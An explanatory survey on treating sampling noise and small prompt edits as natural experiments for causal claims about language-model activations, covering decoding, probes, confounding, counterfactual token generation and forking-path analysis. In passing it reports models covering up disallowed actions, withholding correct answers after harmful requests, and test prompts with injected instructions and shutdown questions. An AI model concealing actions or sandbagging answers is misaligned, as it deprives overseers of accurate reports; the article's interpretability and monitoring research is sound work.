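# Sampling randomness and small prompt changes as natural experiments on language model activations

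## Sampled text, activations and natural experiments

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It can answer the same prompt in different ways, and a trivial change to the prompt, such as a different name at the top of a résumé, can change the answer. Researchers can use this variation to study why a model acted as it did. They compare runs that differ by chance, or by one small edit to the text, and try to learn whether some internal property of the network affects its behaviour. They do this without altering the network's internals. The logic comes from economics and medicine, where a "natural experiment" is real-life variation that serves roughly the same purpose as a randomised trial.

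Demand for such answers has grown because AI developers now have incidents to explain. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts by models to cover up disallowed actions. Investigations of these cases often depend on finding out what was happening inside the model when it acted, or which parts of its context led to the decision.

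### How a model picks the next token

Models read and write in tokens, units that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Generation starts from a prefix: the prompt plus whatever part of a response the researcher keeps fixed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, lay out what happens next. The network's layers turn the prefix into one vector of numbers for each token position. The vector at the last position, $h$, can carry information from the whole prefix, because a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on earlier ones. A matrix $W$ and a bias vector $b$ then convert $h$ into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary:

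$$z = Wh + b$$

These scores can be negative and need not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function makes probabilities out of them, with a setting $T$, the temperature, that controls how sharply the best-scoring tokens dominate:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a customer-support system with four possible next tokens, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Only the temperature differs between the columns below.

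| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A program called the decoder then chooses a token at random. It lays the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, draws a pseudo-random number from that interval, and takes the token whose stretch contains the number. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.70 falls past the stretch for "look up order", which ends at 0.637, and selects "escalate case". At temperature 0.5, the same draw selects "look up order", whose stretch then ends at 0.869. The seed is the number that starts the pseudo-random generator, so it fixes the whole sequence of draws.

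The decoder appends the chosen token to the text, the network processes the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the response ends. One complete response is called a rollout. Because every token becomes input for all later ones, a single draw can make two rollouts very different. In the toy case, the draw determines whether a customer's complaint goes to a database or to a human.

The network's computation is deterministic when the weights, input and numerical conditions are fixed, so the same prefix always produces the same activations and probabilities. Two rollouts from one prefix therefore have identical activations until the first token at which they differ, and any later difference in activations comes from the difference in text. On a shared commercial service, details such as which other requests the hardware is processing at the same time can shift the probabilities slightly,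 even with a fixed seed. Hydari and Iqbal therefore treat a seeded run as reproducible only when the model, context, decoder settings and numerical environment also match.

### Reading and editing a network's internals

An activation is the vector that a model computes at a given layer and token position. A feature is a direction or a single unit in activation space that researchers take to stand for some property, such as "this request is harmful". The feature may not actually stand for that property, so Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define a feature in purely geometric terms and treat its meaning as an empirical question.

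Researchers can find features by training a probe, a simple classifier or regression that reads a property off activations, on labelled examples such as activations from honest and dishonest answers. They can also use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that needs no labels and learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of entries in a large learned dictionary. Researchers then look at the texts on which each entry is active and try to name it. They turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, but recent work disputes this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in one type of layer are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron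 contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that a network's own neurons are its understandable building blocks. The reasoning behind natural experiments is the same whether a researcher measures probe outputs, dictionary entries or neurons.

Two other techniques change activations. Steering adds a vector to them while the model generates text, so that $h$ becomes $h + \Delta h$, and the researcher checks whether behaviour changes. Patching replaces activations in one run with activations recorded from another. If patching one position makes the first run produce the second run's answer, that position carries information that later computation uses.

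All of these tools can fail in known ways, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) lists several. A feature from a sparse autoencoder can respond to exactly one concept and still have no effect on the output. A probe can pick up a correlation that the network never uses. Patching can locate information without identifying it.

### Confounding, and what a lottery does about it

Among American men born in the 1930s, each additional year of schooling went with about 7% higher earnings, according to *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), the Nobel Prize's popular account of that year's economics prize. But some people are talented at both studying and working and would have earned well anyway, so this difference doesn't establish that an extra year of school raises anyone's pay by 7%. Talent is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both the supposed cause, schooling,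 and the supposed effect, earnings. Causation can also run backwards. High minimum wages might go with high unemployment because employers can pay less when jobs are scarce, and low pay then leads to demands for a higher minimum.

Potential outcomes give a compact way to write the difficulty down. (The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended it to other data.) Let $D_i = 1$ if person $i$ receives some treatment and $D_i = 0$ if not. Let $Y_i(1)$ be the outcome that this person would have with the treatment, and $Y_i(0)$ the outcome without it. The effect on person $i$ is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. Nobody ever observes it, because each person goes down only one of the two roads. Researchers aim instead for the average effect over a group:

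$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)]$$

The obvious estimate compares the treated with the untreated, and it splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid D=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid D=0] = \mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0) \mid D=1] + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid D=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid D=0]\big)$$

The first part is the average effect of the treatment on those who got it. The part in brackets is the difference there would be between the two groups even if nobody had been treated. In the schooling example, this includes the difference in talent. Random assignment makes the part in brackets zero on average, because who gets treated then doesn't depend on talent.

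In a natural experiment, something other than the researcher assigns a treatment effectively at random. The classic example is the American draft lottery of the Vietnam era. *Lifetime Earnings and the Vietnam Era Draft Lottery* (Angrist, 1990) used it to estimate how military service affected men's later earnings. Simply comparing veterans with other men would be misleading, because men with poor civilian prospects were probably more likely to enlist. But the lottery gave each birth date a random number from 1 to 365, and only men with numbers at or below a cutoff (195 for those born in 1950) could be drafted.

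Earnings records show that the two groups started out alike. In 1969, white men born in 1950 who later became draft-eligible earned on average $2 less than the rest of their cohort, a difference well within chance. The gap was $234 in 1970, the year they could be drafted, and $326 in 1971. Angrist concluded that in the early 1980s white veterans still earned about 15% less than comparable men who had not served. In *Long-term Consequences of Vietnam-era Conscription*, Angrist and Chen used the same lotteries with census data for 2000 and found that the loss was close to zero.

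The draft lottery randomised eligibility rather than service, a distinction that is also important for language models. Many eligible men failed the medical examination, and others volunteered regardless of their lottery number. Eligibility reduced white men's earnings by about 2 to 3%. To estimate the 15% reduction from service itself, Angrist had to use the lottery as an instrument, a source of variation that shifts a suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause.

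### A feature that goes with misbehaviour

A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, describes a feature that was active when a model misbehaved. The model sometimes withheld the correct answer to a multiple-choice question when a harmful request came before it, and a feature that the researchers named "refuse and redirect" was consistently active across these prompts. On other text, the feature was active where the model detected harm in a request and offered an alternative. Although the feature's activity matched the behavior well, the researchers still had to ask whether it caused the withholding.

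There are three possible explanations for such a pattern. The feature may cause the behaviour. The behaviour may instead activate the feature, because each token a model writes becomes input for the next step. A model that has begun to write a threat will therefore have threat-related features active from then on, whatever led it to start. Finally, the feature and the behaviour may share a cause. Joshi and colleagues make this point about refusals. A layer's activations may predict refusal very accurately because another concept, in earlier layers, drives both the activations and the refusal.

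In the notation above, each rollout is a unit, $D$ marks whether the feature is high, and $Y$ is 1 if the model misbehaves and 0 if not. The bracketed term is the difference in how often the high-feature and low-feature rollouts would have misbehaved if the feature had been low in all of them. We have no reason to expect this difference to be zero.

Better tools for reading activations may not solve this problem. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from language models and made small edits to the prompts to find out what had caused them. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of those edits. Agents with activation-reading tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript, although the tools' output did change their answers. When Karvonen and colleagues inspected that output, they found that it almost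 always described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but rarely indicated whether one caused the other. This is roughly what we would expect if the information in the activations is correlational.

The usual response is to intervene. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) argues that picking out features from naturally generated text yields candidates, and that only a direct change to the activations can show that a candidate matters. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) relies on interventions for the same reason. Steering does test the first of the three accounts, because the researcher sets the feature and nothing upstream does. But an added vector may push the network into a state that it never reaches unaided, a general concern that *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) raises and then checks for its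 own edits. A behaviour that appears only in such states is weak evidence about why the model misbehaved in an ordinary run. Evidence from unedited runs is therefore useful too, provided that something in those runs varied as if at random.

### Two places to find such variation

The first kind of natural experiment is repeated sampling, in which the researcher holds the prefix fixed and lets the decoder draw again. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, a job description and a résumé and asked whether to interview the candidate, yes or no. They ran each prompt 100 times. On eight of the prompts the answers were mixed, with "yes" in 46% of runs on average. All runs of a given prompt began from the same words and hence the same internal state, so only the random draws made the answers differ. The method can't be used where a model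 always gives the same answer, and Macar and colleagues chose both the model and the eight prompts because the answers varied.

The other source is a pair of prompts that differ in one small respect. The same résumé test kept the résumé constant and varied the candidate's name across four versions, stereotypically male or female and stereotypically Black or White. In another test, Macar and colleagues asked a different model multiple-choice questions, each 100 times unchanged and 100 times with a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They kept 40 questions on which the remark raised the share of that answer by at least ten percentage points. For each of these, they found a written chain of reasoning that reached the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. Chance plays a smaller part in this design because the researcher chooses the edit. The comparison is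 fair because the rest of the prompt stays the same.

In both designs, the text changes first. The decoder samples a token or the researcher swaps a name, and this usually changes many activations at once. Switching from a stereotypically White male name to a stereotypically Black female one can change features for gender, ethnicity and much else that the model associates with either. A researcher who wants to estimate the effect of a single feature is in the same position as Angrist, who wanted to estimate the effect of military service when the lottery had randomized only draft eligibility.

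## Deciding which effect a random seed can reveal

A random draw in the decoder can affect a feature only by changing which token comes next. Whether repeated sampling can answer a question therefore depends on where the suspected cause lies between the draw and the outcome.

### From random draw to outcome

The activations at the last position and a random draw together determine the next token. That token affects the activations at its own position and every later one, which affect later tokens, and the finished text determines the outcome. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) represents this process as a causal graph in which the noise at each step is independent of everything before it, so no arrow runs from activations to the noise. There is also no arrow from a token to earlier positions, because attention in these models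 uses only the current and earlier positions. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that each activation therefore depends only on the text up to its own position.

The graph can also be a set of structural equations, each of which gives one variable as a function of its direct causes. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, does this with the interval method described earlier, so that a token is a function of the probabilities and one number between 0 and 1. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, use another method, the Gumbel-max trick. It is also what most current inference software uses, because it runs faster on graphics processors, according to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*. Write $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, $A_t$ for all the activations there, and $h_t$ for the last-layer vector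 among them. Then:

$$A_t = f(x_1,\dots,x_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = W h_t + b$$

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_i \,\big(z_{t+1,i} + T\,U_{t+1,i}\big), \qquad Y = g(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

The sampler adds a separate noise value $U$ to each candidate token $i$'s logit and picks the token with the highest total. To generate each noise value from the Gumbel distribution, it draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes $-\ln(-\ln u)$. With this noise, the sampler picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. The function $g$ is whatever rule scores the finished response.

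Suppose a model receives a doubtful request, and its reply can begin with any of three tokens. At temperature 1, we can use the log probabilities of these tokens as their scores.

| First token | Probability | Score | Noise, run 1 | Total, run 1 | Noise, run 2 | Total, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.10 | −0.59 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Sorry | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −1.40 |
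| First | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.40 | −1.21 | 0.70 | −0.91 |

Run 1 begins with "Sorry" and run 2 with "Sure". The runs differ only in the noise, and fixing the noise fixes the whole response. Common filters work within the same method. For example, top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens by setting every other token's score to minus infinity before adding the noise.

### Why nothing before the fork explains the difference

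A block is all the continuations sampled from one prefix. They share the same activations up to the branch point, where the prefix ends, so a probe applied at the last token of the prefix returns one number for the whole block. That number can't explain why one continuation refused and another complied.

Comparing members of the same block removes many confounders. The prompt's topic, difficulty and tone, and anything the network has computed about them, are constant within a block, so they can't explain a difference between its members. In the schooling example, this would be like comparing copies of one person.

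All runs in a block share the same prefix, so a feature at the branch point has only one value in the block. Sampling from that prefix alone can't reveal the feature's effect, even though the feature may strongly influence the probabilities and may be why a model misbehaves in 30% of runs rather than 3%. A researcher who wants to study that effect needs different prefixes. If the researcher pools several prompts and finds that the probe's reading correlates with misbehaviour, the correlation comes from differences between prompts, which no random draw produced.

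### Why sampling cannot separate a feature from its text

After the fork, features differ between continuations. But a feature's value is computed from activations, which are computed from the text, so the exact text determines the feature. If $F$ is 1 when the feature is high and 0 otherwise, then $P(F=1 \mid \text{text})$ is always 0 or 1.

Standard methods for removing confounding also require overlap, which means that both treated and untreated cases must be possible at every setting of the variables a researcher holds fixed. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, illustrate the problem with polite and rude emails. To learn whether politeness brings quicker replies, a researcher has to adjust for everything else in the email that affects the reply, such as its topic. Adjusting for the whole text would cover all of this, but the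 whole text also determines whether the email is polite, so no email has the same words and the opposite tone. The same difficulty arises with a feature inside a language model, except that the network, rather than a person, reads the text.

Sampling more rollouts doesn't separate the feature's effect on the outcome from the effect of the words. If rollouts share a prefix and continue with the same sentence, the feature has the same value at the end of that sentence in all of them. A rollout with a different value contains different words, and those words may affect the outcome in ways that don't involve the feature.

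In theory, activations also determine the text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. Activations are a very smooth function of the model's weights, so two prompts can give the same activations only for a vanishingly small set of weights, and neither random initialisation nor ordinary training lands in that set. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding two prompts with the same activations, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact input from activations. Adjusting for the full activation vector therefore amounts to adjusting for the whole text.

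Many different texts can give the same value of a single feature, such as "this request is harmful", and a researcher can compare them. Isolating the feature would require one text with two values of it, which never occurs in ordinary runs. Steering can create that case, but *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) gives a proof that steered states almost surely match none that a prompt can produce.

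Gui and Veitch address this problem for text data by discarding the parts of the text that reflect only the treatment and adjusting for the rest. They train a network to predict each document's outcome twice, once as if the document were polite and once as if it were rude, and adjust for those two predictions. This works only if the remaining text leaves politeness uncertain. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) calls that condition uniquely fragile for text, where the representation used for adjustment may itself encode the treatment. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) generated texts to vary chosen features and still found significant bias in the simple estimate. They reduced it by separating treatment information from the covariates. Someone trying the same on a model's internal features would have to argue that the rest of the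 text could have occurred with either value of the feature, which is hard when the feature's meaning is uncertain.

### Known odds for tokens, none for features

Tokens are in a much better position. The noise that selects a token is independent of the prompt, of the activations and of all later noise, so a token choice is a true randomised experiment. Writing $do(x=a)$ for setting the next token to $a$ by hand:

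$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{prefix},\, do(x=a)] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{prefix},\, x=a]$$

Within one prefix, continuations that happen to begin with "Sorry" have the same average outcome as continuations sampled after forcing "Sorry". Comparing simple averages is therefore enough to estimate the effect of that token.

Pooling prefixes is riskier because the odds differ between them. Suppose a researcher samples 100 continuations from each of two prefixes, and the first token has no effect on misbehaviour in either.

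| | Prefix A | Prefix B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Sorry" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Misbehaviour rate, whatever the first token | 10% | 50% |
| Runs with "Sorry" (misbehaving) | 90 (9) | 10 (5) |
| Runs with another token (misbehaving) | 10 (1) | 90 (45) |

In the pooled data, 14 of the 100 "Sorry" runs misbehave, against 46 of the 100 others. "Sorry" appears to prevent misbehaviour, although it does nothing. The known probabilities repair this. In inverse-probability weighting, each run counts in proportion to one over the probability of the token it received:

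$$\hat{\mu}_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{x_i = a\}\,Y_i}{p_i(a)}$$

For "Sorry" this gives $(9/0.9 + 5/0.1)/200 = 30\%$. For the other tokens it gives $(1/0.1 + 45/0.9)/200$, also 30%. The software has to compute these probabilities in order to sample, so researchers don't have to estimate them and risk getting them wrong, as they do in most observational studies.

The weights must use the probabilities after temperature and filtering. Sampling can't reveal the effect of a token that the filter removed, because that token has probability zero. The probabilities should also come from the program that did the sampling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that training software and sampling software assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities,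 so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. A given 20-token sentence whose tokens each had a probability of one half comes up about once in a million draws, so its weight would be very large.

A single feature has no such odds. When the model samples either "Sorry" or "Sure", every feature at the new position has at most two possible values, and all the features that differ change together with the token. Features for apology, refusal and harm are then perfectly correlated, and no statistical method can separate their effects. Political scientists have the same problem with human readers. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) points out that analysts can usually randomise only whole texts, although they want to study a hidden property such as a mention of military service. The text also fixes other properties that may be correlated with that one, and *Causal Inference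 with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the length of a candidate's biography as an example.

Longer continuations weaken the correlation because sampling can produce many different texts rather than two. A researcher could then regress the outcome on several features at once. But this isolates the effect of one feature only if the text affects the outcome solely through the measured features, which random sampling doesn't guarantee.

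### Four questions and what each one needs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions onto a ladder with three rungs. Association asks what goes with what, intervention asks what happens on average if somebody changes something, and a counterfactual asks what would have happened in a particular case that went another way. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to interpretability and stress that evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next. Four questions about a feature $F$ and an outcome $Y$ are easy to mix up:

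| Question | Quantity | What it needs | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the feature predict the outcome? | $P(Y=1 \mid F)$ | Recorded runs | Association |
| What does a piece of text do? | $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(x=a)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(x=b)]$ | Repeated sampling, or known token probabilities | Intervention |
| What does the feature do? | $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(F=1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(F=0)]$ | An edit to activations, or an instrument | Intervention |
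| How much of the text's effect does the feature carry? | The effect that disappears when the feature stays at its value under the other text | An edit that leaves the text alone | Counterfactual, in general |

Prediction is often enough for monitoring. A probe that predicts a model's misbehavior is useful even if the feature it reads doesn't cause that misbehavior.

Repeated sampling gives the strongest evidence about the effect of text. To estimate the effect of a single feature, a researcher must either edit the feature or argue that the text affects the outcome only through that feature, which is the exclusion restriction that instruments depend on. The researcher must also define the question more precisely, because "setting the feature high" could mean at one position or all of them, in one layer or several, and by a little or a lot.

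The last question is how much of an effect passes through a particular feature, which is called mediation. Suppose that beginning with "Sorry" rather than "Sure" lowers misbehaviour by 40 percentage points. A researcher keeps the word "Sorry" but holds a refusal feature at the value it has after "Sure", and the reduction falls to 10 points. On this measure, the feature accounts for 30 of the 40 points. With people, such questions are counterfactual (the top rung), because nobody can observe the same person's mediator both with and without the treatment. With a network, the researcher can run both texts, read the feature in each, and patch one value into the other run, so interventions are enough to estimate averages over many runs. But the estimate requires combining one text with the other text's feature value, and overlap failure means this combination doesn't occur in unedited runs.

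Questions about a single incident, such as whether a particular run would have gone well with one word changed, are still counterfactual questions, on the top rung of the causal ladder. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a model that names blue as its favourite colour and adds that it is the colour of the sea. If a researcher replaces "blue" with "purple" and samples afresh, the model may continue with something unrelated, such as thanks for the question. If the researcher also reuses the original noise, the model in the example goes on to mention lavender. Restarting from the same seed isn't enough to reuse the noise, because the edited prefix is now part of the input and the random numbers no longer line up with the same positions. Chatzi and colleagues therefore save the state of the random generator at each step. Ravfogel and colleagues instead work backwards from a finished text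 to noise values that could have produced it.

Even then, the answer depends on how the software samples. In the example with three first tokens, suppose an edit to the prompt changes the probabilities of "Sure", "Sorry" and "First" from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Under Gumbel-max with the same noise, one third of the runs that originally began with "Sorry" would still do so, five ninths would switch to "Sure" and one ninth to "First". Under the interval method, the draws that gave "Sorry" lay between 0.5 and 0.8, so two thirds of them would now give "Sure", one third would still give "Sorry" and none would give "First". The two methods agree on every probability before and after the edit, so no number of samples could distinguish them. An investigator can look up which method the software used, but the verdict on the incident would still depend partly on an engineering choice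 unrelated to the model. Averages over fresh noise don't depend on that choice, which is a good reason to prefer them where they answer the question.

### When the same text gives different activations

The equations assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order in which the software adds numbers. Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main reason that identical requests get different answers even at temperature 0, where the decoder always takes the top token. The same batch gives the same result every time, so the differences come from changes in server load rather than from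 parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which had been a common explanation.

The lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 giving it as "New York City". Such splits happen when the top two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one set-up, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another.

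Rounding seems to provide the missing variation, because the activations differ while the text stays the same. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured these differences in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size moved the activations at the end of the prompt by about 1%. Across all the configurations compared, fewer than one probe verdict in a thousand changed at that position. By the twentieth generated token, changing the batch size in bfloat16 had left the two runs on different tokens in 25% of cases. At that token, across all configurations, verdicts changed in 12.9% of the cases where the generated text had diverged, but in only 0.15% of those where the recorded tokens matched. So rounding affects probes mostly by changing the text, and after that the variation is the usual kind, between runs with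 different text.

The remaining rounding noise is too small to be of much use. Suppose that moving a feature across its full range changed the misbehaviour rate by 20 percentage points, and that rounding moved the feature by 1% of that range. If the effect is proportional, the rate shifts by 0.2 points, and detecting that reliably around a base rate of 50% would take roughly a million runs in each group. Khatri also found that the noise has no consistent direction and spreads across activation space much as ordinary variation does, so it disturbs many features at once and can affect the output through any of them. On a commercial service, the noise also depends on other people's traffic, which doesn't vary randomly with known probabilities. A researcher who controls the hardware could add noise to one chosen feature instead, but that would require editing the model's internals.

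Removing rounding differences therefore makes more sense than exploiting them. All 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's responses were identical when it used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In a separate speed test, the faster version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach in a widely used inference program. Khatri found that 32-bit arithmetic also kept every generated token the same across batch sizes. Researchers who keep the faster 16-bit settings can expect the activations they record before a fork to differ by around 1% within a block. Much larger differences probably mean that the prefixes were not identical.

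## Finding branch points and measuring how each choice shifts the outcome

Repeated sampling is useful only if outcomes vary, so researchers first look for prompts that a model responds to in different ways. They then cut one response at many points, sample new continuations from each cut, and look for places where the mix of outcomes changes sharply. These are the useful branch points, because the text the model happens to sample there affects the outcome.

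### Prompts that can go either way

Responses sampled from the same prompt often differ in behaviour. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski et al., 2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, on six sets of prompts. These included harmful requests, text with injected instructions, and multiple-choice questions on matters such as shutdown. The researchers sampled ten responses to each prompt and recorded whether each one showed a given behaviour. The behaviour appeared in some but not all of the ten responses for 23% to 88% of prompts, depending on the model and the dataset.

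These figures are probably too low, because ten responses can miss a rare outcome. If a model misbehaves 5% of the time, all ten responses will be clean about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$). A researcher would need about 60 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once.

Prompts that produce a given outcome about half the time are easier to find, and their outcome depends more on the sampled text. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) ran a model ten times on each of 1,000 maths problems and kept ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

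### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for single tokens that redirect a whole response, which they call forking tokens. They studied GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with a procedure called Forking Paths Analysis:

1. They generate one response, the base path, by always taking the most likely token. At each position, they also record the probabilities of the likeliest alternatives.
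2. At each position, they take up to ten tokens that have a probability of at least 5%. They attach each one to the base path up to that point and sample 30 continuations.
3. A second language model extracts the final answer from each continuation.
4. They combine the answers into outcome distributions.

If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers after token $w$ at position $t$, the distribution for the position as a whole is

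$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\, o_{t,w}$$

Comparing $o_{t,w}$ for two tokens at the same position gives the effect of choosing one over the other. Following $o_t$ along the base path shows when the outcome became settled.

In one example, a question required identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Until token 34, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At token 34, the base path named Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967, and the outcome distribution concentrated on her name. Other forking tokens looked trivial, such as two opening brackets before unnecessary remarks in the solution to a maths problem.

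Bigelow and colleagues use two statistical methods to find such tokens automatically. Change-point detection reduces each $o_t$ to its distance from $o_0$, the distribution at the start, and tests whether this series contains sudden breaks. Survival analysis covers the tokens that the base path did not take. At each position, the hazard $h_t$ is the total probability of alternatives that would shift the outcome distribution by more than a threshold. The chance of avoiding all of them up to position $t$ is

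$$S(t) = \prod_{t' \le t} (1 - h_{t'})$$

(The paper prints $1-\prod h_{t'}$, but that quantity rises along a response, while its curves fall.) For a yes-or-no outcome, the threshold used for the survival figures below is a shift of about 42 percentage points.

| Task | Responses with a change point | Average survival to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin flip | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
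| Maths, multiple choice | 30% | 0.33 |
| Maths, free answer | 27% | 0.18 |
| Exam questions, multiple choice | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

The examples are persuasive, but the percentages are less certain. On the coin task, the model's answer was nearly always settled from the start, yet the average survival was only 0.20. That implies an 80% chance of sampling a token that moved the answer by 42 points, which is hard to reconcile with an answer so certain at the outset. Some of these hazards may therefore be noise.

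The way Bigelow and colleagues average the continuations may add to it. They weight each sampled continuation by its probability, but likely continuations already appear more often in the sample, so their likelihood is counted twice. The weighting also favours short continuations, which have higher probabilities. A plain average would avoid both problems.

The change-point detection software rescales each series, so tiny fluctuations in a flat one can look like breaks. The researchers tuned a noise setting by hand and added random noise to suppress these false alarms.

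The method also takes a lot of compute, about a million tokens for each base path. When Bigelow and colleagues reduced the 30 continuations to between 10 and 20, they found very similar numbers of change points. But the smaller samples were subsets of the larger ones, so we can't tell from this agreement how many of the change points were real.

### Whole sentences as steps

A chain of reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, so later studies split it into sentences. Bogdan and colleagues took one correct and one incorrect response to each of their ten problems. The responses averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers sampled 100 rollouts for each sentence.

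To measure the importance of a sentence $S_i$, they compare two sets of final answers. In one set, the model continues after $S_i$. In the other, it starts again just before $S_i$ and writes a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence summarises the difference between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ in one number, which is zero when they are the same:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P \,\|\, Q] = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

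Often the new sentence means the same as the old one, and such rollouts say little about what the old one contributed. Bogdan and colleagues therefore use a second network to score how similar the two sentences are in meaning, and keep only the rollouts in which they differ. Writing $A_{S_i}$ for the final answer with the original sentence and $A'_{S_i}$ for the answer after resampling:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

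Sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or go back over earlier steps scored highest on this measure, and calculations scored lower. An older method ranks calculations highest. It interrupts the model after each sentence, forces it to answer at once, and measures how much the forced answer changes.

A problem asking how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has shows why resampling and forced answers disagree. The model first reasoned that five base-16 digits at four binary digits each make 20, which is one too many because the leading 6 needs only three. In sentence 13, it planned to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and the share of correct final answers rose sharply. Forcing an answer at that point misses the change because the model has not yet done the conversion. Calculations change the forced answer, but an earlier plan may already have made those calculations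 likely, so resampling is better for finding branch points.

It also takes much more compute, so researchers would like a way to choose where to resample that takes little compute. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*, a paper on training reasoning models, argues that the obvious candidate, entropy, mostly tracks freedom of wording. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible next tokens, so it can be high when a model is unsure which of two synonyms to use, even if both lead to the same answer. Bigelow and colleagues likewise found almost no relation between the probability of a token and the chance that it was a change point.

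*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) instead proposes a version of the forced answer that needs little compute. At each line break, the software adds a phrase such as "So the final answer is" and reads the probabilities of the first answer token. It then resamples from just before the step that changed these probabilities most. In one chain with 128 line breaks, the changes in the probability of success summed to 1.56 across ten branch points chosen this way, against 0.44 across ten chosen by entropy. One of the paper's three versions of the method ranked first in all eight combinations of model and benchmark.

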